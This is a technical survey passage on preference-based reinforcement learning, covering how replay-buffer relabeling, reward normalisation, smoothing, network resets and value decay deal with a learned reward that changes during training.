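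Replay priorities are harder to deal with. Prioritized replay draws a transition more often when the critic's error on it is larger, measured as the difference between the target y and the critic's estimate Q(s,a). In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the probability of drawing a transition was proportional to the square root of its priority, which the program computed when it added the transition and again whenever it drew the transition. Refitting the reward model changes the reward and therefore the error, but the old priority stays until the next draw.

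Stale priorities delay learning most on the transitions where the critic had fitted the old rewards best. Suppose that before the refit the critic had learned the value of the first step of segment A perfectly, so Q(s,a) and the target were both 40.4 and the priority was close to zero. The refit lowers the reward by 0.7 and the target to 39.7. The critic's estimate is now 0.7 too high, but the program will seldom draw the transition to correct it because the stored priority is still close to zero.

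The delay can be long. At the Atari settings, the program draws 800,000 transitions between refits from a buffer of a million, an average of 0.8 draws per transition. Even if every transition were equally likely to be drawn, about 45% would not be drawn before the next refit. The agent's own transitions stay in the buffer for a million steps, or ten refits. One of these with a tenth of the average probability would be drawn only 0.8 times, on average, before the program deleted it. Its reward would be correct whenever the program computed it, but the critic might never be trained on it.

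Blondé and Kalousis tried prioritized replay in SAM and found that it kept the agent from consistently learning good behaviour. They suspected the learned reward was the cause. If the discriminator mistakenly gives a transition a high reward, the error looks large and the program draws that transition too often. They mention this result in passing, without figures. Ibarz and colleagues used prioritized replay throughout and still trained successful agents on several games, but they did not compare it with uniform sampling. Their reward stayed fixed for 25,000 updates at a time, which left time for many priorities to be updated to match it. This may be why prioritized replay caused them less trouble.

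PEBBLE avoids stale priorities because SAC samples transitions uniformly. With prioritized replay, PEBBLE would need to either reset all priorities to the same value after each relabeling or recompute them by running the critic and target network over the whole buffer.

Running averages can also retain old rewards. Some programs rescale the critic's targets by the mean and spread of the targets so far, to cope with rewards whose size varies. Blondé and Kalousis found one such method, Pop-Art, useful in the original SAM. Two years later, Blondé and colleagues found no benefit from it, and it made results considerably worse on two simulated walking and hopping tasks. They attribute this to the running averages, which still include rewards from earlier versions of the reward network. Ibarz and colleagues instead normalized the reward model itself. Every 100,000 steps, they set its mean to zero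 and its standard deviation to 0.05 over the clips the teacher had compared. The current model rescores those clips each time, so no old rewards enter the calculation.

An error can also occur in the relabeling loop itself. Replay buffers usually work as a ring. Once every slot is full, the program returns to the first slot and replaces the oldest transition. A loop that relabels from the first slot to the current writing position covers every transition until the buffer fills, but after that it misses the slots beyond the writing position. If the program has replaced 50,000 of a million transitions on its second pass, the loop relabels those 50,000 and leaves the other 950,000 with stale labels. A run too short to fill the buffer would not reveal the bug.

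### Relabeling in later methods

Relabeling the whole buffer became a standard part of preference-based reinforcement learning for simulated robots, largely because later researchers started from PEBBLE. SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net all extend PEBBLE and keep its relabeling step. SURF adds automatically labeled pairs of clips to the human comparisons, RUNE rewards the agent for exploring where its reward models disagree, and Meta-Reward-Net uses the critic's performance to improve the reward model. The code that Lee and colleagues released with *B-Pref* also made PEBBLE easy to adopt as a baseline. It includes scripts for running PEBBLE with six kinds of simulated teacher, such as one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and one that gives more weight to the end of a clip.

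More recently, all the methods compared in *PRIMT* inherited relabeling from PEBBLE. The traffic controller in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* uses it outside robotics. Relabeling carries over easily because it needs only a reward model that can be rerun on stored experience, regardless of the learning algorithm or who provides the preferences.

Such widespread use is weak evidence that relabeling helps. When every method in a comparison relabels, the results cannot isolate the effect of relabeling. Neither Kostrikov and colleagues nor Ibarz and colleagues compared recomputed rewards with stored ones, but PEBBLE's ablation did.

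## The case for limiting how fast the reward changes

After PEBBLE relabels its replay buffer, all the stored rewards come from one reward model and are consistent with one another. But relabeling changes them all at once, which also changes the critic's targets. Standard critic training assumes a fixed reward, which relabeling does not provide.

Without relabeling, the rewards in the buffer change gradually. Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 transitions when the program refits the reward model, and the agent adds 20,000 more before the next refit. The share of labels from the new model rises from zero to 17% over that period. The critic's average target drifts slowly, but similar transitions have contradictory rewards. Relabeling removes the contradictions but changes every old label at once. If the reward itself changed more slowly, the critic could in principle have both consistent labels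 and targets that it can follow.

### How far a refit can move the values

For a fixed policy, the value of an action under a reward r is

Q(s,a) = E[r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) + …]

where E denotes the average over everything that might happen after the agent takes action a in state s. Changing the reward has no effect on the states that a fixed policy visits, so the old value can be subtracted from the new one term by term. With Δ = r_new − r_old at each step,

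Q_new(s,a) − Q_old(s,a) = E[Δ₀ + γΔ₁ + γ²Δ₂ + …]

If no reward changes by more than ε, the right-hand side is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals ε / (1 − γ). Therefore

max|Q_new − Q_old| ≤ max|r_new − r_old| / (1 − γ)

PEBBLE uses γ = 0.99, so its values can move by up to 100 times the largest change in reward. Christiano and colleagues used γ = 0.995 for their simulated robots, which makes the factor 200. SAC's entropy term does not affect this bound, because for a fixed policy it is the same before and after the refit. The bound also holds for the best values any policy could achieve, so it still applies if the agent adapts fully to each reward.

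Values move by the full amount only when every reward changes by the same amount in the same direction. This happened in the earlier example, where the average reward per step fell from 0.4 to 0.1 and the value of the next state fell from 40 to 10. If a reward changes by 0.7 at a single step that the agent passes once, no value moves by more than 0.7. If rewards increase at some steps and decrease at others, their effects on values partly cancel.

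The bound describes the correct values, which the critic approaches only over many updates. If the program split a refit into ten equal parts, each part could move the correct values by at most a tenth as much, but the total change would be the same. Slowing the reward change therefore helps only if the critic makes useful progress toward the correct values between parts.

### Changes unrelated to preferences

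Some changes in the reward do not reflect anything that people have said. One is a shift in the zero point, which comparisons of equal-length clips leave undetermined. If a refit adds a constant c to the reward of every step, the totals of two segments of H steps both rise by Hc, and the predicted preference becomes

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A + Hc) / (exp(R_A + Hc) + exp(R_B + Hc))

Adding a constant c to the predicted reward at every step multiplies each term in the preference probability by exp(Hc), where H is the segment length. This factor cancels when the segments are equally long, so those comparisons can't determine c, no matter how many people make. Its value depends instead on incidental details of training, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the batches. Comparing segments of different lengths would determine c, because the constant would change the longer segment's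 total reward more.

When rewards range from −1 to 1 and γ = 0.99, adding just 0.1 to every reward raises every value by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. The best policy stays the same because all actions gain the same amount, but the critic has to learn a large change that doesn't help the agent.

If episodes can end early, the shift can also change behaviour. An action that makes a robot fall and end the episode ten steps later gains only about 1 from the shift, while one that keeps it upright indefinitely gains 10, so the agent has an extra, unintended reason to stay upright. Christiano and colleagues replaced early endings with a penalty because the agent could have learned about the task from the endings rather than from human feedback. Removing early endings also prevents a constant shift from favouring longer episodes.

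The size of the rewards can drift too. Bai, Zhao and colleagues point out in *STAR* that the usual loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected segment grows, however large the gap already is. In the earlier example, segments A and B had totals of 0.4 and 1.6 after the refit, and the model gave B a probability of 0.77. If training continued on the same comparison until the probability reached 0.99, the gap would almost quadruple, from 1.2 to 4.6, even though the person's opinion had not changed.

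STAR, which builds on PEBBLE, trains the reward model towards a probability of 1 − ε for the preferred segment instead of 1. This minimizes the loss at a finite reward gap between the two segments, ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Without STAR's other main component, this change raised the return on Cheetah-run from 491.5 to 579.7 and the success rate at opening a window from 10% to 41%. Bai and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting. They did not measure how far the rewards moved between refits, so the result does not show that a steadier reward caused the improvement.

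### Normalising the reward

Christiano and colleagues' normalisation deals with both kinds of drift. They normalised each network in the ensemble separately before averaging the outputs, and set the standard deviation to 1 for the simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the reward model every 100,000 steps and chose the same standard deviation of 0.05 by experiment. They say that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward and that this setting is important for stable training.

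PEBBLE relies instead on a tanh function that keeps rewards between −1 and 1, which Lee and colleagues added to make reward learning more stable. At γ = 0.99, this bound keeps the correct values between −100 and 100, ignoring the entropy term. Rewards can still change quickly within their bound. A single refit could in theory change a reward by 2 and a value by 200, and a reward can still shift by about 0.1 wherever the outputs are not already close to the limits.

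Normalising can also change the reward when the raw reward stays the same. Suppose that the compared clips have an average reward of 0.2 per step and a standard deviation of 0.5. A step with a raw reward of 0.7 then has a normalised reward of (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.0. As the agent improves, better clips join the set and raise the average to 0.3. If the standard deviation stays the same, the step's normalised reward falls to 0.8. Every other normalised reward also falls by 0.2, which lowers every value by 20.

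Normalisation removes reward shifts that come from the network but can introduce others that come from the choice of clips. A program could avoid introducing these by always computing the average over the same reference clips. Either way, it has to relabel the buffer after normalising, because the old labels are on a different scale.

### Value overestimation with little feedback

An uncorrected shift also makes the critic's accuracy hard to measure. Bai and colleagues tested whether critics overestimate values when feedback is scarce. They trained agents on Cheetah-run with 100 comparisons and averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. They took the correct value to be the discounted return that the current policy earned under the task's true reward.

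The estimates were 32% too high for SURF, 25% too high for Meta-Reward-Net and 7% too high for STAR. All three methods relabel, so stale labels cannot account for the errors. STAR's second component keeps the policy close to actions that are well supported by data in the replay buffer.

The critic, however, learns from the reward model, while the comparison uses the true reward. Suppose a policy earns a true reward of 0.5 per step, which gives a value of 50. If the learned reward is 0.1 too high everywhere, the correct value under that reward is 60, and a perfectly trained critic would appear to overestimate by 20%. The percentages may therefore combine errors in the reward model with errors in the critic, including outdated value estimates.

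Bai and colleagues measured overestimation on one task with one amount of feedback, and they gave no figure for PEBBLE. They varied the amount of feedback on Walker-walk but reported only performance there. Their results are consistent with the idea that scarce feedback inflates values but do not test it.

### Smoothness over states and slowness over time

In SAM, the imitation method that computes rewards when transitions are sampled, the critic never trains on a stale label. Blondé and colleagues still found SAM unstable. They point out that the critic's target depends on both the target network and the learned reward, and both change during training. The reward changes partly because the discriminator trains alongside the policy, which also happens in on-policy imitation. In off-policy imitation, the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert from a mixture of past policies in the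 replay buffer, and random batches from that mixture can differ considerably.

Neither Pop-Art nor normalising returns directly with running averages steadied the critic. One problem is that the averages include outdated rewards. Blondé and colleagues suggest that normalisation also slows the critic's response when the reward is changing fast.

A gradient penalty on the discriminator made a much larger difference. The penalty adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

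λ · E[(‖∇D(s,a)‖ − k)²]

Here ∇D is the rate at which the discriminator's output changes with the state and action, k is the desired rate, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the discriminator from giving very different outputs to nearly identical steps. Without it, the reward can have narrow peaks at the expert's steps. Bootstrapping then passes those peaks to the critic, and the policy learns to favor them.

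The experiments used simulated bodies ranging from a double pendulum to a humanoid, with at most ten expert recordings and five random seeds. Without the gradient penalty, the agents earned almost no reward on most tasks. Spectral normalisation, another way of constraining the discriminator, helped slightly, and adding randomness to the labels for expert steps helped more, but the agents still performed far worse than the expert. With the penalty, they came close to the expert's performance. The penalty was not necessary in on-policy imitation, and the agent learned faster without it on two of five tasks. Blondé and colleagues take this as a sign that bootstrapping is the weak point.

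A later study of more than 500,000 trained agents confirmed that the penalty improves performance, but found that common techniques such as dropout and weight decay can often do as well. The penalty itself may therefore matter less than preventing the discriminator from overfitting.

This is evidence for a reward that is smooth over states, which is different from one that changes slowly over time. Smoothness limits how much the reward differs between nearby states at any one time, while slowness limits how much the reward of a given state changes between updates. Adding 0.1 to every reward leaves the gradients unchanged, so a penalty on the reward's gradient would stay the same, but every value would move by 10. Conversely, a reward with a sharp peak can stay fixed throughout training.

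Smoothness may still make reward changes easier to learn. If the old and new rewards are both smooth, their difference is smooth too, so nearby states need similar corrections. Updating the critic at one state then tends to improve its estimates at neighbouring states. But Blondé and colleagues did not vary how fast the reward changed, so we can't tell from their experiments whether slowing it would have helped.

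### Revising the reward every episode

Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did vary how the reward changed over time. They trained teams of agents with QMIX, an off-policy algorithm that learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team. The environment supplied a fixed reward, and the program added a second term:

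F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w₅φ₅(s)

The five features φ include how well the team covers its targets and how crowded the agents are. A small language model turned an operator's instruction into five weights between 0 and 5. The weighted features are used to compute a term F that is added to the reward, a method called potential-based reward shaping. If the weights stay fixed, adding F does not change which policy is best, because its positive and negative terms cancel along the agent's path.

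Keddouri and colleagues compared four conditions:

- No shaping: the agents received only the environment's reward.
- Unsmoothed revision: the program asked the language model for new weights at every episode and used them immediately. The weights varied because the operator's instructions changed on a schedule and because the model's answers were slightly random.
- Smoothing: the program moved the weights only a fifth of the way towards each new answer, following w ← 0.2·w_new + 0.8·w.
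- Phased freezing: the program divided training into phases and changed the weights only at the start of each phase.

Each run lasted 100,000 episodes, and the replay buffer held the latest 5,000. The program stored the finished rewards and never recomputed them. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the success rate, in percent, over five random seeds.

| Condition | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | SMAC 3m |
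|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4 ± 5.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.5 |
| Unsmoothed revision | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 95.0 ± 2.4 | 96.4 ± 4.3 |
| Smoothing | 86.7 ± 2.7 | 95.9 ± 1.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| Phased freezing | 84.1 ± 4.6 | 94.4 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |

In Simple Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Revising the reward without smoothing reduced success on every seed, to between 11.7% and 18.0%. Smoothing and phased freezing both did significantly better than no shaping, and did not differ significantly from each other.

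Unsmoothed revision did much less harm in the other tasks. In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food that they can only lift together, and without shaping they almost never learn to do so. All three shaped conditions solved the task, including unsmoothed revision. In SMAC 3m, a small battle from the game StarCraft II, the agents already won nearly every time. Unsmoothed revision lowered the average slightly and made results more variable.

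Keddouri and colleagues suggest that the danger of an unstable shaping reward depends on how well the agents do without shaping. If the agents cannot learn at all without it, even an unstable extra reward is better than none. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they have only one task at each level of competence, and the tasks also differ in length, frequency of reward and type of cooperation.

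### What smoothing changed

These results are the most direct evidence for a slower reward, but it is unclear why smoothing helps. With a smoothing factor of 0.2, the weights complete 89% of a change within ten episodes. That is much less time than it takes to refill a buffer of 5,000 episodes, or than the 200 episodes between target network updates. After a lasting change in the operator's instructions, agents with smoothed weights would still train mostly on old labels for thousands of episodes.

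Smoothing reduces random variation between the language model's answers. If the random errors were independent from one episode to the next, smoothing would cut their typical size to about a third. Phased freezing removes this variation within each phase. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a less noisy reward rather than from giving the critic more time to adapt.

A preliminary test with one seed is also hard to reconcile with a simple effect of speed. Final success on Simple Spread was 76% with a smoothing factor of 0.01 (the slowest setting), 42% with 0.1, 86% with 0.2, 57.5% with 0.3 and 85% with 0.5. Keddouri and colleagues attribute the result at 0.01 to adapting too slowly, but even at that setting the weights complete 95% of a change in about 300 episodes, a small part of a 100,000-episode run.

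The damage also depended on the learning algorithm. When Keddouri and colleagues replaced QMIX with VDN, which adds up the agents' values, success on Simple Spread was 80.0% without shaping, 75.2% with unsmoothed revision and 81.6% with smoothing. The loss from unsmoothed revision was about 5 percentage points, down from 59 with QMIX and smaller than the variation between seeds. On SMAC 3m, the agents won every battle in all completed VDN runs. On Level-Based Foraging, all the runs with unsmoothed revision failed and only one with smoothing gave a usable result, so Keddouri and colleagues draw no conclusion from that task.

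In a further test, Keddouri and colleagues took a trained Simple Spread team with a success rate of 80%, changed the weights once to match a new instruction, and trained for another 5,000 episodes. They did this with three instructions, and success fell to 0% for two and 0.5% for the third. Fixed weights do not change which policy is best, so the old policy should have remained a good one, and the failure must have come from the training process. A single abrupt change may have been enough to cause it. However, they report no control run that continued with the old weights, so restarting training with new settings may also have contributed.

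The main experiment has a similar gap. Keddouri and colleagues list stale labels and a target that moves faster than the critic can follow as separate causes of failure, but unsmoothed revision produced both, and no condition used relabeling. The program could have stored the five feature values for each state and recomputed F with the current weights. If relabeling had restored success under unsmoothed revision to around 85%, stale labels would have been the main cause, whereas the moving target would have been if success had stayed near 15%. Without that condition, the experiment cannot show how much each cause contributed, and Keddouri and colleagues make no claim about it. It is also unclear why the effect was so large when the shaping term was only about 5% of the size of the environment's reward.

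### The cost of delaying corrections

A reward that changes slowly also takes longer to reflect people's feedback. Suppose PEBBLE applied the same smoothing factor of 0.2 once per feedback session. If the refitted rewards for the first steps of segments A and B stay at 0.1 and 0.6 in later sessions, the agent receives the following smoothed rewards.

| Feedback session | A's first step | B's first step |
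|---|---|---|
| Before the judgment | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| First | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Third | 0.46 | 0.50 |

B's step has the higher reward only after the third session. With 20,000 steps between sessions, the agent would spend 40,000 steps learning from a ranking the reward model had already corrected. The person might also waste comparisons on behaviour they had already rejected.

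Ibarz and colleagues tested the extreme case, a reward that never changes. They took the reward model from the best run on each Atari game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept changing, even though a fully trained reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The agent found behaviour that the frozen model wrongly rewarded, so its predicted reward rose as its game score fell. With continued feedback, annotators could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common.

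When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

The experiments with frozen reward models also give a rough indication of how much a changing reward hurt performance. Freezing the model kept the reward fixed but brought no significant gain, even in the games where the agent did not exploit the model. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that training the agent and the reward model together is not inherently a problem. Their agents computed rewards when they sampled experience and had 100,000 steps between refits, so the result may not extend to PEBBLE's shorter intervals.

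How much harm a limit does depends on which changes it slows. Removing a shift that adds the same constant to every reward delays no correction, because comparisons of equal-length clips contain no information about the constant. Averaging out random variation does little harm if the average follows real changes quickly. Slowing changes in the relative rewards of different behaviours is riskier, because people's judgments are meant to produce those changes.

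One compromise is to phase in each refitted reward model over part of the interval between sessions. In PEBBLE, where that interval is 20,000 steps, the program could use a weighted average of the old and new models' rewards for the first 2,000 steps, with the new model's weight rising from zero to one. Stored labels would go out of date whenever the weight changed, so during those steps the program would need to compute rewards with both models each time it sampled from the buffer.

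## The case for clearing the learned value as well

Phasing in a new reward gives the critic more time to adjust, but it still starts from its old estimates. A training program could instead remove those estimates, for example by resetting the critic's weights to random values. The argument for doing so is that relabeling corrects only the stored rewards, while an earlier reward still affects the agent's networks and which experience is in the buffer.

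### Where an old reward survives

The critic is the most obvious place where the old rewards still have an effect after relabeling. In the earlier example, relabeling left the target at 39.7 because the critic's value for the next state was still 40.

That 40 comes from the target network, so resetting only the critic achieves little. A new critic starts with outputs near zero, but the old target network still gives it targets of about 39.7, so it starts relearning the erased values. The program has to replace both networks at the same time.

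The actor contains no value estimates, but it has learned to choose actions that the old critic rated highly. If the program resets the critic and keeps the actor, the new critic first learns what the old behaviour is worth under the new reward, which is a sensible starting point. Meanwhile, SAC keeps adjusting the actor towards actions to which the untrained critic assigns high values, and this can destroy skills that were still useful. A program could avoid this by holding the actor fixed until the critic has had some training.

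SAC programs usually train their networks with the Adam optimiser, which also retains information from past updates. It stores a running average of each weight's gradients and another of their squares. With the usual settings, half of the first average comes from the last 7 updates and half of the second from the last 693. Adam divides each step by the square root of the second average. A critic that had fitted the old reward well would have had small gradients, so large gradients after the reward model is refitted could briefly make its steps six or seven times the normal size.

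Researchers disagree about whether resetting the optimiser matters. *Augmented Bayesian Policy Search* (2024), a method that combines critics with a statistical search over policies, resets every critic's optimiser whenever it moves to a new central policy, because the critics then have a new Q-function to learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found that resetting the optimiser had almost no effect, because its averages update quickly. PEBBLE makes 20,000 updates between sessions on locomotion tasks, so the old averages disappear early in each interval. On its shortest Meta-world schedule, about 9% of the old squared-gradient average would remain after 2,400 updates.

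### Behaviour that an earlier reward encouraged

A buffer with correct labels can still reflect an old reward, because that reward determined what the agent did. If the agent mostly behaved as in segment A, most of the stored transitions show that behaviour. Relabeling gives them low rewards but cannot add examples of the behaviour that people prefer.

This affects the questions people answer as well as the critic's training. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran PEBBLE on a simple task in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal. The segments that the program selected for comparison typically lay outside the region that the current policy visited, whether it chose them at random or because its reward models disagreed about them. People's answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to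 improve the agent's next decisions. Hu and colleagues think this explains why elaborate ways of choosing queries often do hardly better than random choice.

Their method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), makes two main changes to PEBBLE:

- Near on-policy queries: the program picks segments at random from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. They come from recent versions of the policy, so the agent does not need to collect extra experience for the queries.
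- Hybrid replay: half of each training batch comes from those recent trajectories and half from the whole buffer. Once people have given all their feedback, the program returns to sampling uniformly.

Suppose the buffer holds 200,000 transitions and each trajectory has 1,000 steps, so the last ten trajectories make up 5% of the buffer. In a batch of 1,024, uniform sampling draws about 51 recent transitions, while hybrid replay draws about 538. The critic therefore corrects its values much sooner in the states the agent now visits. Older transitions appear half as often as under uniform sampling, so values learned from the old reward should last longer in the states they cover.

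QPA also cuts each compared pair into many shorter pairs to get more training data for the reward model. Over five runs, it outperformed PEBBLE and SURF by a wide margin on all six locomotion tasks, using the same number of comparisons. When Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time, near on-policy queries helped, and hybrid replay alone gave slightly better results on some tasks. They describe combining the two as indispensable. Since PEBBLE already relabels its buffer, stale labels cannot explain the improvement. But the experiments do not show how much of it came from correcting old value estimates faster and how much from other benefits of training on recent behaviour.

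Hu and colleagues found that performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer, which supports concentrating feedback on recent behaviour. But Heo et al. argue that this concentration can make the guidance too local and lead the critic to overestimate values. Their method, PoLiCER, therefore combines queries about behaviour that is likely under the current policy with selective resets of the reward model and Q-function, based on the critic's outputs. They report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that methods for choosing queries don't account for how little of the possible behaviour the collected comparisons cover.

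### Periodic resets

Nikishin and colleagues proposed resets for a different problem, which they call the primacy bias. An agent that overfits to its earliest experience can lose the ability to learn from later experience. They demonstrated the bias by using SAC to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. After the agent had collected 100 transitions, they updated it 100,000 times on those alone and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

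The remedy takes three steps:

1. At fixed intervals, the program replaces the weights of the last few layers, or of the whole network, with new random values. Where the algorithm has a target network, the program resets that too.
2. It keeps the replay buffer.
3. It goes straight back to the normal cycle of acting and learning, with no special training for the new weights.

How much to reset depends on the algorithm. For SAC, whose small networks took joint angles and similar measurements as input, Nikishin and colleagues reset the networks entirely every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, a version of SAC that learns from camera images, they reset the last three of seven layers. For SPR, a relative of DQN that plays Atari games, they reset only the final layer, every 20,000 steps. They suspect that much of what an Atari agent learns is in the earlier layers, which turn the screen into useful features.

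The table gives their results. On Atari, 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human player's score. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of all runs, so a few extreme games have little influence on it.

| Agent and benchmark | Measure | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Interquartile mean | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Median | 0.433 | 0.512 |
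| SPR, 26 Atari games | Mean | 0.578 | 0.911 |
| SAC, simulated robots | Interquartile mean | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots | Interquartile mean | 569 | 762 |

The rewards in all these experiments were fixed, so the gains did not come from removing an outdated reward. The gains show that a critic can have trouble learning from good data because of its own training history. A changing reward could make this problem worse, but the experiments did not test that.

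The size of the gain also depended on how many updates the agent made per environment step. With 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. PEBBLE makes only one, so a similar reset might help it much less.

Resets also make the agent temporarily worse. On Cheetah-run, where SAC already did well, performance dropped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps. But the agent made 32 updates per step, so 3,000 steps included 96,000 updates. PEBBLE usually makes one update per step, so it would need 96,000 steps to make as many, nearly five times the interval between its feedback sessions on locomotion tasks. If PEBBLE reset its networks after every session, the agent might never recover fully before the next one, and people would have to compare clips of clumsy movement.

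Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the agent on the stored data for a while after each reset, before it acts again. Alternatively, the program could mix the actions of the old and new agents for a time. The first suggestion suits preference-based learning well, because relabeling has just given all the stored data correct labels, and the person does not have to judge anything while the critic trains on them.

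### Moving weights partway back

A full reset can be excessive when the reward has changed only slightly. Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset* that hard resets can discard valuable knowledge and are a poor choice when the best weights for the new data lie close to the old ones. Their soft resets adapt the amount of forgetting to the data.

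Before each update, the program estimates how far the weights should move for the network to predict the newest data well. It then starts the update from

κθ + (1 − κ)μ₀

where θ is the current weight, μ₀ is the average value of that weight at initialisation, and κ is between 0 and 1. If κ = 1, the weight stays where it is, and if κ = 0, it returns to μ₀. The program also raises the learning rate when κ is low, so that the network adapts faster. It can estimate κ separately for each weight or share one κ across a layer. Galashov and colleagues report good results in supervised learning and in off-policy reinforcement learning.

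Moving the weights partway back changes the values by a different proportion. Suppose a critic has three layers, no constant terms and the ReLU activation, which sets negative signals to zero. If μ₀ = 0 and every weight shrinks to 0.9 of its size, each output is multiplied by 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A value of 40 becomes 29, which is closer to the correct value of 10. But a shared κ shrinks all the other values by the same factor, so the critic still ranks the actions in the old order and has to learn the new ranking from the relabeled data.

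### Value decay

Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, act on the values themselves instead of the weights. They designed the method for machines that wear out or otherwise change while an agent is operating them. At each update, the program samples states at random from all the states the system could be in, whether or not the agent has visited them, and applies

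Q(s,a) ← (1 − η)Q(s,a) + ηb

where b is a baseline value, often zero, and η sets the rate of forgetting. For SAC, the program samples actions as well and adds a term to the critic's loss that pulls Q(s,a) towards (1 − η)Q̄(s,a) + ηb. This term contains no reward. Where the agent still has relevant experience, ordinary training counteracts the decay, and elsewhere the value drifts towards b.

Störck and colleagues also derive when forgetting is better than keeping. Suppose that the critic last learned about an action τ steps ago, and that the correct value changes by at most Δ per step. Let S be the critic's error at that time plus Δτ, which is the most the old estimate could be wrong by now. Let D be the distance between the baseline and the current correct value. After τ rounds of decay,

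error ≤ (1 − (1 − η)^τ) · D + (1 − η)^τ · S

The bound is a weighted average of D and S. If S is larger than D, complete forgetting (η = 1) gives the lowest bound, and if S is smaller, no forgetting (η = 0) does. It is usually unclear which is larger, so a value of η in between is a compromise.

In the earlier example, a refit lowered the correct value of a state from 40 to 10. With b = 0, the old estimate is wrong by 30 and the baseline by 10, so clearing the estimate is better. If the refit had lowered the correct value only to 35, the old estimate would be wrong by 5 and the baseline by 35, so keeping the estimate would be much better. The two errors are equal when the correct value is 20.

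The baseline b is hard to choose in preference-based learning because refitting the reward model can shift the zero point of the reward. All correct values then shift, but b does not. A program that uses value decay should therefore also normalise the reward, or set b from the average reward under the current reward model.

Störck and colleagues tested the method in six environments, adding it to DQN or SAC, with ten random seeds each. Three of the environments change the physics, and three change the reward. The table compares value decay with PPO by average return during training.

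| Environment | What changes | PPO against value decay |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Force on the cart | PPO higher |
| MountainCar | Engine power | PPO higher |
| InvertedPendulum | Mass of the cart | PPO's return drops sharply late in training |
| MultiPadLunarLander, discrete actions | Reward for each landing pad | PPO higher |
| MultiPadLunarLander, continuous actions | Reward for each landing pad | About equal |
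| ChooseBox | Sign of the reward | PPO fails to learn |

Value decay beat plain DQN or SAC in all six environments. It also beat periodic resets in all six, though only narrowly on the two lunar landers. It had the best average rank, slightly ahead of PPO, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison with resets may not apply to a relabeled buffer. When an environment changes, its old transitions become misleading, and a newly reset critic learns from them again. In preference-based learning, the physics normally stays the same and relabeling corrects the rewards, so a reset critic would have good data. This also weakens the case for value decay, because where the buffer contains relevant transitions, the program can calculate a proper target instead of pulling the value towards an arbitrary baseline. Decay would be most useful for states and actions that the buffer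 does not cover.

Realistic states are also hard to sample at random when the agent sees camera images or has many joints. Störck and colleagues list this as the main practical limitation, along with the need to tune the rate of forgetting and the number of samples.

### Giving the critic the reward as an input

A critic retains values learned from the old reward because it outputs only one estimate for each state and action, whatever the reward function. If it also took as input a short vector z encoding the current reward function, it could learn Q(s,a,z). After a refit, the program would change z, and the estimates for the old reward would remain available under the old z.

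In *Dual-Force*, Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius (2025) use this idea to learn a range of skills from recorded data. Their reward changes at every iteration, partly because the program keeps adjusting the balance between differing from other skills and imitating an expert. A network trained beforehand on many reward functions turns a sample of states and their rewards into z, which the critic and the policy both take as an extra input. Kolev and colleagues say this stabilises training, and that storing each z lets the agent return to any skill it has learned. They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, Solo12, without human preferences.

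To use it with PEBBLE, a program could score a few hundred stored states and actions with the refitted reward model, encode the results as the new z, and then train Q(s,a,z) on the relabeled buffer. But the critic has not been trained on this z, so its first estimates depend on how well it generalises from earlier ones. If people reject behaviour that every earlier reward model favoured, the critic might still give that behaviour a high value. The encoder also needs training on rewards that resemble the ones people's judgments will produce, which are hard to predict.

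### Planning with the current reward

An agent can avoid much of the problem by calculating values when it needs them. It learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses this model to choose actions.

1. The program proposes many possible sequences of actions.
2. The dynamics model predicts the states that each sequence would lead to.
3. The current reward model scores every predicted step, and the program adds up the scores.
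4. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the state it reaches.

Refitting the reward model changes the scores in the third step, so it affects the next decision. The dynamics model needs no correction, since people's preferences do not alter how a robot moves.

However, plans are short. If an agent looks 15 steps ahead with γ = 0.99, those steps contain only 14% of the discounted value of a constant reward that continues forever. Many planners therefore add a critic's estimate for the last predicted state. That estimate has a weight of 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, so the plan's score still includes most of the old value. Planning without a critic works best when the consequences of an action appear quickly.

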